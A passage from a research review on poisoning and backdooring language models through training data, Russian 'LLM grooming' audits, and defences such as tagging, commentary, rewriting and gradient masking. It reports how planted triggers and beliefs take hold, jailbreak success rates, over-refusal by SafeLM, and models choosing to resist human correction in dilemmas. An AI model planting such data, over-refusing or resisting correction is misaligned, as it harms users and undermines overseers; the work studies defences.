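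Clean data can even help the attacker, at least in fine-tuning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written while instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others. In the first dataset, the name and the task always appeared together, so nothing in the data linked German to the name rather than the task. The clean lists added examples of the task without the name or the German instruction. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

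The number of planted tokens may matter more than their share of the training data for biases too. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of planted tokens can be worked out from their results. Their 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points before fine-tuning. Their 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points, although it trained on 11 times as much text overall. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size as well as data.

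It also concerns a subject that few web pages cover, how Citroën compares with Renault for driving on rough roads. By contrast, millions of pages discuss the war in Ukraine, and many of them contradict whatever an attacker might plant. A model's answers on such a widely discussed subject could be much harder to change.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything does seem to need a share of the corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

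Δ = (P_poisoned / P_clean) − 1 ≈ C ε^a

*C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results, and both depend on the model's size and the length of training. If an attacker has a fixed amount of text, ε and the damage both shrink as the corpus grows. With *a* = 1, a corpus ten times as large would cut the damage to a tenth. With *a* = 2, the value that standard assumptions about smooth loss functions predict, it would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and much of the paper is about why.

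### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant text for language models is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Hardly anyone reads them, and The Decoder cites an estimate that one gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

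The pages have reached the raw material for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports finding 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all of them came from one monthly snapshot of two billion pages, they would be 0.002% of it. Although 40,000 is 160 times the number of documents in the Souly experiment, the comparison means little because those documents trained models to respond to a phrase that had almost no other use.

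DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from the Pravda pages, because most of the pages did not yet exist in December 2023, when the training data ends for the model it used. That model was Llama 3.1 405B, one of the few very large base models open to the public. DFRLab also tested it on older propaganda. Given the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a different Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may not have memorised them. Even when a model can recite an article, it may not present the article's claims as true when someone asks about them.

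#### What audits of chatbots measured

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counting as repetitions some answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

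Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times, in Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to back up a falsehood. Nearly all the citations came in response to very specific claims that no reputable outlet had covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids, and argue that they explain the citations better than grooming does. A chatbot with live search fetches pages when the user asks a question, so it finds only propaganda when no one else has written about the topic.

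NewsGuard's wording partly supports this reading. According to Meduza (2025), NewsGuard accused the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", and a model can retrieve a page that was never in its training data. The difference between retrieval and training matters because a developer can block a website from search results in a day but can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

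Several groups published new measurements in 2026. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics with little mainstream coverage for its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined what four AI search assistants told people about Latvia's parliamentary election.

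| Audit | Answers | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Support for Kremlin-linked false claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | Support for the sanctioned group's claims | About 17% (52% rebutted them) |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Repetition of false or contested claims | About 70% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 18,263 | Citation of sources that hostile states own or influence | Russian 34.6%, English 9.8%, Latvian 4.0% |

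Most of the spread between 5% and 70% probably reflects the choice of questions. GDI targeted the gaps where Alyukov and colleagues had found the problem, so its figure describes the worst case, not what a typical user would encounter. The Latvian audit counted citations, which can appear in an answer that disputes the source. The differences it found between languages fit the data-void explanation. Citations of hostile-state sources did not increase as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.

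*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), the most recent and most reassuring study, reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier audits suggested, even when asked about stories the Kremlin is promoting. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier, higher figures mainly to the small numbers of questions and models tested.

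Propagandists can create data voids themselves, however, by inventing stories that nobody else has a reason to cover. Researchers could test whether such stories have also entered a model through training by asking it the same questions with search switched off. Ideally, they would compare versions trained before and after the pages appeared.

### Which filters would catch planted text

The filters that developers commonly use can miss planted falsehoods. Toxicity classifiers detect abuse and quality classifiers detect bad writing, but a false claim can be polite and fluent. Zhang and colleagues think that a perplexity filter might catch gibberish and a toxicity filter might catch some examples of harmful compliance, but that text meant to shift a model's beliefs or make it leak prompts would pass most filters.

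In Graf's results, once the extractor had kept the comments, pages with planted comments passed the remaining filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The filters removed most pages with comments, whether the comments were planted or original. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly found that selecting fine-tuning data for quality removes many openly harmful examples but lets some damaging ones through.

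Deduplication helps when an attacker publishes the same page many times. It would probably remove many of the Pravda network's reposts, though it would keep one copy of each article. It made no difference to Graf's planted comments, presumably because each was on a different page and the program compared whole pages. Rewriting the pages with a language model removed planted gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived with their meaning intact.

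Checking the source works best against a known network. Researchers have already listed the Pravda sites, so a developer can exclude them with a short blocklist. A blocklist can't do much about text that strangers add to respectable sites. In earlier work, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus that Zhang and colleagues drew their data from, so those edits alone could affect nearly 0.3% of that corpus.

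Graf and colleagues suggest judging parts of a page separately. An extractor could drop comments or send them through a stricter filter, and a developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Comparing snapshots of a page would show which text had recently appeared. With these measures, a corpus would also lose some useful discussion, since honest people write comments too.

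A classifier for planted text would need very high recall to stop a determined attacker. If an attack fails with 100 planted documents and works with 250, a filter that catches 60% of the 250 would probably defeat it. Against 10,000 planted documents, the filter would have to catch 99%. Planted documents are so rare that nearly everything it flagged would be a false positive, but developers could perhaps accept that if it flagged only a thousandth of the corpus. Knowing what to look for is harder, because planted text can look like ordinary prose. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which a model learned a planted response even though the prompt that triggered it never appeared in the training data.

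An attacker has to choose the text first, as Anthropic notes, and the developer can then inspect both the corpus and the trained model. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers also plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several rates, and check which ones remain at the end. This would measure how much planted text it takes to affect a finished model trained at full scale on a real pipeline.

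## What can be done with harmful text other than deleting it?

Developers can keep harmful text and tag it, comment on it or rewrite it. In experiments on small models, these methods have usually prevented harmful output better than deletion did. Developers can also train a model so that only a removable part of it learns from dangerous pages, which limits the damage from labelling mistakes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with three billion parameters or fewer.

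A developer could train on the earlier forum thread, in which a man boasts of cheating his customers, unchanged and then steer the finished model, as in the 4chan experiment. The methods below instead change what the model learns from the thread.

### Tagging

The smallest change is to leave the text as it is and label it as harmful. Two research groups developed this method for toxic text in 2023.

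In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues had a program score each sentence and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model trained on all the text, with the loss

Loss = −log p(text | marker)

The vertical bar means "given", and the model learns what kind of text follows each marker. After training, the developer puts the "good" marker before everything the model writes. The model has still learned vocabulary, facts and what an insult looks like from the insults in its training data, but it gives insults a low probability after the "good" marker.

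These models had only about 100 million parameters. Tagging cut their unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and balanced safety and general ability better than the other methods tested, including deletion. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA compared two ways of tagging pretraining text for toxicity. MEDA puts a numerical toxicity score before the text, while INST uses a plain sentence to label the text as toxic or non-toxic. INST worked better, lowering the probability of toxic output by up to 61% without reducing accuracy on five standard tests. It also made the models slightly better at detecting bias. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, found that deleting toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity.

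Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used tags in a larger model, the 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM. Two classifiers scored each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe harm), and the team kept the higher score. They then inserted a warning tag at about 5% of positions, chosen at random, in the unsafe pages. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives to the tag becomes a running estimate of how unsafe a text is.

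A search method called SafeBeam uses this estimate while the model writes. It generates several continuations and computes the probability that the tag would come next after each one. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and keeps the most likely of the rest. If someone asks SafeLM about the dishonest tradesman, a continuation that starts to explain his trick should get a higher tag probability than one that warns his customers. But SafeBeam only compares the continuations with each other, so if all of them are harmful, it still discards only half.

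To test the tags, the team gave their models ordinary instruction training that included some refusals, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, was about 8% for the model trained with tags in pretraining and about 30% for a model trained with them only in instruction training.

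This comparison probably overstates the benefit of early tags, because the first model also seems to have been trained on the rest of SafeLM's special data. That data alone lowered the rate to 20%, so the tags and the search account for a fall of about 12 points.

As with steering, anyone who downloads the weights can switch SafeBeam off, or ask a model trained by Korbak's method for "bad" text.

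### Adding commentary

A developer can also keep the thread and insert a comment on it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) did this with short first-person reflections, written as if by the assistant the model would later become. After the man describes charging for a repair he never made, the inserted text might read, "She paid because she trusted him. I wouldn't help anyone do this."

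The team started with a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and power. They scored a corpus of 500 billion tokens with the SafeLM classifier and treated documents that scored three or more as harmful. These documents contained 5.5% of the tokens. The team added an equal amount of harmless text so that the model would not connect moral reasoning only with toxic pages. The two sets together made up about 10% of all documents.

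An open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote a reflection for each document, averaging 53 tokens. The team inserted it at a random point in the document, after a special marker that later introduces the assistant's replies in conversation. The model being trained learned from both the document and the reflection, but it could not use the reflection when predicting the rest of the document. It therefore learned how each document continued as well as what the assistant should think of it. The reflections added only 0.55% to the training text.

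The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. It then fine-tuned them all in the same way on 300,000 conversations, in which the answers followed the constitution and cited its articles.

#### Commentary against deletion

To test deletion, the team gave one model of each size the same documents in the same order but excluded the harmful ones from the loss, so the model did not learn to predict them.

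The main test has 678 questions, each with four options, one of which follows the constitution. In one question, the organiser of a composting scheme wants more households to join. One option, publishing figures on the waste the scheme saves, follows the constitution. Another, hanging door tags that shame households that haven't joined, breaks the constitution's rule against manipulation. The team also checked whether the models prioritised values such as truthfulness and creativity in the way the constitution implies.

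| Test | Reflections from the start | Harmful text filtered out | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters: choices that follow the constitution (guessing gives 25%) | 37% | 30% | 26% |
| 1.7 billion parameters: hard questions only | 35% | 27–29% | 27–29% |
| 3 billion parameters: agreement with the constitution's priorities (guessing gives 50%) | 65% and 75% (two versions) | 28–32% | 28–32% |

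Commentary did better than deletion in every row of the table. The figures for priorities are weak evidence, because they rest on a ranking of only 16 values and none differs significantly from chance. Stronger evidence comes from a third test, which used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The larger model with reflections chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. Filtering produced no such improvement.

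However, the filter was inaccurate. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 check 975 documents that the classifier had given the top score of five. Claude confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% to be harmless. Typical mistakes included source code, chemical safety sheets and spam. Documents with a score of three made up more than half of those above the cut-off, and 85% of them deserved a lower score. By these figures, at least three in five of the deleted documents should have been kept. The experiment shows that commentary works better than deletion when the labels are bad, but deletion with a more accurate filter might have done better.

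Classifier mistakes do much less harm when flagged text is kept and given commentary than when it is deleted. If the classifier flags a safety sheet by mistake, the sheet gets an unnecessary remark, but the model still learns from it.

#### The importance of later training

The benefit of the reflections depended heavily on the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the three-billion-parameter model with reflections chose the risky option in the dilemmas only 2.8 points less often than the unfiltered model. The gap grew to 18.2 points after fine-tuning on conversations written in the style of the reflections. Most of that advantage did not appear when the fine-tuning used the original answers to the same prompts. Minder and colleagues argue that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character established in pretraining, a link they call persona binding.

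Fine-tuning data affected jailbreak success more than anything done in pretraining. Across the five smaller models, average attack success ranged from 13.9% to 19.4% after fine-tuning on the matching conversations and from 35.1% to 43.7% after fine-tuning on the original answers. A developer who mainly wants to prevent jailbreaks should probably improve the post-training data first.

Pretraining with reflections taught the model something that fine-tuning had not. In one test, the team removed from the fine-tuning data every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with reflections still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, while the unfiltered model never did.

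The wording of the reflections mattered too. Third-person comments and neutral summaries hardly improved the smaller model's score on the constitution test, so the gain did not come simply from adding clean text.

The results were good except on dilemmas about resisting correction by humans, where the unfiltered three-billion-parameter model behaved best. The category is small, but the exception is worrying because a developer would not want to make a model less willing to accept correction while making it more honest.

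Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples also weakened the models' refusals, whether or not they had trained on reflections. They complied with 20% to 60% of plain harmful requests, up from about 2%. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples prevented this.

Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as pretraining the larger model. The number of GPU-hours depends on the size of the corpus, not the size of the model. At the same rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need about 390,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $780,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

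### Rewriting

Rewriting replaces the thread altogether, for instance with an article on how dishonest tradesmen operate and how to avoid them. This keeps most of the facts but loses the boastful tone.

For SafeLM, Maini and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite pages with scores of one to three in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons, adding context about why the content was harmful. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with little explanation. In the new version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynching was and how racism led to it. The rewritten corpus has more than 100 billion tokens.

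The team turned pages with scores of four or five into conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and the other refuses, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. They then turned these conversations into what they call moral education: articles about the ethics of the request.

They added these kinds of text one at a time and measured attack success after instruction training and fine-tuning on mathematics. The last column is the average over nine tests of general ability.

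| Pretraining text | Attack success | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus tags, with SafeBeam | about 8% | not given |

Training only on the safest pages made the model easier to misuse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without harmful patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Adding rewritten pages more than made up for this, and each later addition helped further. How much each addition helped may depend on the order, since moral education might have helped less if tags had been added first. The small differences in general ability look like noise.

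Much of the improvement appeared only after the mathematics training. Immediately after instruction training, all the models refused most harmful requests, so they would have looked alike on an ordinary safety test. Before any post-training, however, the SafeLM base model completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for the one trained on unfiltered text.

SafeLM may refuse too many harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Minder and colleagues, using other tests, found that the released SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models of the same size. Their fine-tuning lowered SafeLM's rate to 17.3%, but the model then complied with more harmful requests.

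Rewriting might also teach a model that anything presented as education is safe. In an earlier online report, also called *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder's team found that SafeLM was unusually weak against harmful requests framed as educational. They suspect this happened because SafeLM had learned about harmful subjects largely from text in that style, but they did not test this by training a model on pages rewritten in other styles.

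Rewriting, like commentary, limits the damage from a wrong label. One of the models that Maini and colleagues tried as a judge gave a score of four to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses because the writer had joked about the Earth ending in a ball of fire. A filter would have deleted the article, while a rewriting program would presumably have kept it and made its tone more serious.

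### When to introduce the changes

The best time to introduce these changes depends on what they are for. Sam and colleagues introduced SafeLM's rewritten pages and refusals, and in some models tags as well, 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Starting later worked better for ordinary text generation but not for SafeBeam.

| Test | Best start with ordinary generation | Best start with SafeBeam |
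|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks optimised against the model (GCG) | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and training with tags for longer strengthens that link. Probes on the models' activations support this, as they separated safe from harmful text most accurately in models trained with tags from the beginning.

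Models that started on the special text earlier also trained on more of it, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. But the earliest start wasn't best everywhere, which suggests that the amount wasn't all that mattered.

Training on the special text from the beginning also seems to preserve some knowledge. The model trained this way averaged 37.2% on seven general tests, compared with 36.1% for the one trained only on safe text. Nearly all of that difference came from a trivia test, where the models scored 12.7% and 6.0%. The rewritten pages apparently supplied facts that the safe pages lacked.

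#### Is midtraining enough?

Minder and colleagues also trained models with reflections added only in midtraining. At both sizes, these models resisted jailbreaks as well as, or slightly better than, models trained with reflections from the start.

This is compatible with Sam and colleagues' results, which also suggest that fairly late exposure can be enough for refusals in ordinary use. They never tested midtraining alone, though, because their latest start left 240 billion tokens of pretraining to go. Minder and colleagues think that reflections a model has seen recently reinforce the refusals it learns in post-training.

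Values seem to take longer to instill. Adding reflections only in midtraining did not improve the larger model's choices in moral dilemmas. Including them from the start of training made risky choices about 19 points less common than adding them only in midtraining. The gap was only about four points in the smaller models, so it may grow with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

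Tice and colleagues found that stories of well-behaved AIs worked almost as well when added late in training as when added early. However, their stories closely matched the test questions, whereas Minder's dilemmas did not resemble the reflections. Late training may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations but less effective at changing what it does in new ones.

The earlier online report reached a different conclusion about jailbreaks. Using reflections from the start of training gave an average attack success rate of 1.7%, lower than midtraining alone. But the unfiltered model's rate was only about 4.6%, which left little room for improvement. After a reader asked whether the differences were statistically significant, the team added error bars, some of which overlapped, and agreed that the tests were close to their limit. The full paper's finding deserves more weight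 because it uses eight tests, including harder attacks.

In this experiment, midtraining also took nearly three times as many training steps as the stage it replaced, because the team placed each document in its own mostly empty block. Packing the documents together would remove most of the extra steps.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Tags, comments and rewritten pages leave the facts in the corpus, so they work poorly for keeping weapons knowledge out of a model. Deletion can keep it out, but Rathi and Radford found that labelling errors quickly make deletion less effective.

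*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called selective gradient masking. Before training begins, the developer sets aside some of the network's parameters for the dangerous subject. When the model trains on a page with the "dangerous" label, the training program computes the usual changes but applies them only to those parameters:

Change to the ordinary parameters = 0

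Change to the reserved parameters = the usual update

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which should remove the subject and leave the rest of the model working.

Masking has an advantage over deletion when the classifier misses some harmful pages. Suppose it catches 90 of 100 pages about growing a virus. With deletion, the model still trains on the other ten and keeps whatever it learns from them. With masking, the reserved parameters have already learned the subject from the 90 labelled pages, so they tend to absorb much of what the model learns from the other ten as well. Removing those parameters then also removes some of what the model learned from the unlabelled pages.

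Shilov and colleagues tested this on small models. They removed one language from a model trained on synthetic stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, masking gave a better balance than deletion or an earlier version of the method between removing the target subject and keeping everything else. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps after masking as after RMU, which makes a trained model forget a subject.

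If the classifier flags a harmless page by mistake, masking does not preserve what the model learns from it, because that knowledge goes into the reserved parameters and is removed with them. A prompt that supplies the missing facts would presumably get around masking, as it does with deletion. Masking does have a practical advantage, since a developer could keep the complete model for approved specialists and release only the reduced one without paying for two training runs.

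The experiments only tested whether a network could store knowledge of particular subjects in a separate set of parameters. It is much less clear that this would work for a tendency such as manipulation, since a model uses the same knowledge of people to manipulate someone as to comfort them.

### Choosing between the options

The right method depends on whether the developer wants to remove facts or change behaviour. Deletion has the best support for removing narrow areas of dangerous knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Masking is a promising addition where labels are unreliable. For fraud, abuse and other conduct that a model needs to recognise, adding commentary to the text and rewriting it both look better than deletion, and they also lose less text when the classifier makes mistakes.

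No published experiment tests all of these options on the same model and corpus, so the results in the last column are not directly comparable.

| Option | What it needs from the labels | Main extra cost | What experiments have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Few missed pages and few false alarms | Scoring the corpus and losing text | Keeps narrow knowledge out of small models, but has done little to prevent harmful behaviour |
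| Tag | Enough accuracy for the tag to carry information | Little in training; slower writing with SafeBeam | Up to ten times less unwanted output in very small models; with SafeBeam, lowered attack success from 20% to about 8% |
| Comment | Few missed pages; false alarms do little harm | About 13,000 GPU-hours per 500 billion tokens, plus matching post-training data | Followed a constitution better than deletion did and reduced jailbreaks |
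| Rewrite | Few missed pages; false alarms lose the original wording | Generating about 100 billion tokens for SafeLM | With refusals and moral education, lowered attack success from 38.8% to 20% |
| Confine to removable parameters | Copes with some missed pages; false alarms lose text | A modified training program | Worked better than deletion when labels were wrong, in small models |
| Add stories of well-behaved AIs | No labels | Generating the stories, and up to four points of general ability | Reduced misaligned choices, most clearly on questions like the stories |
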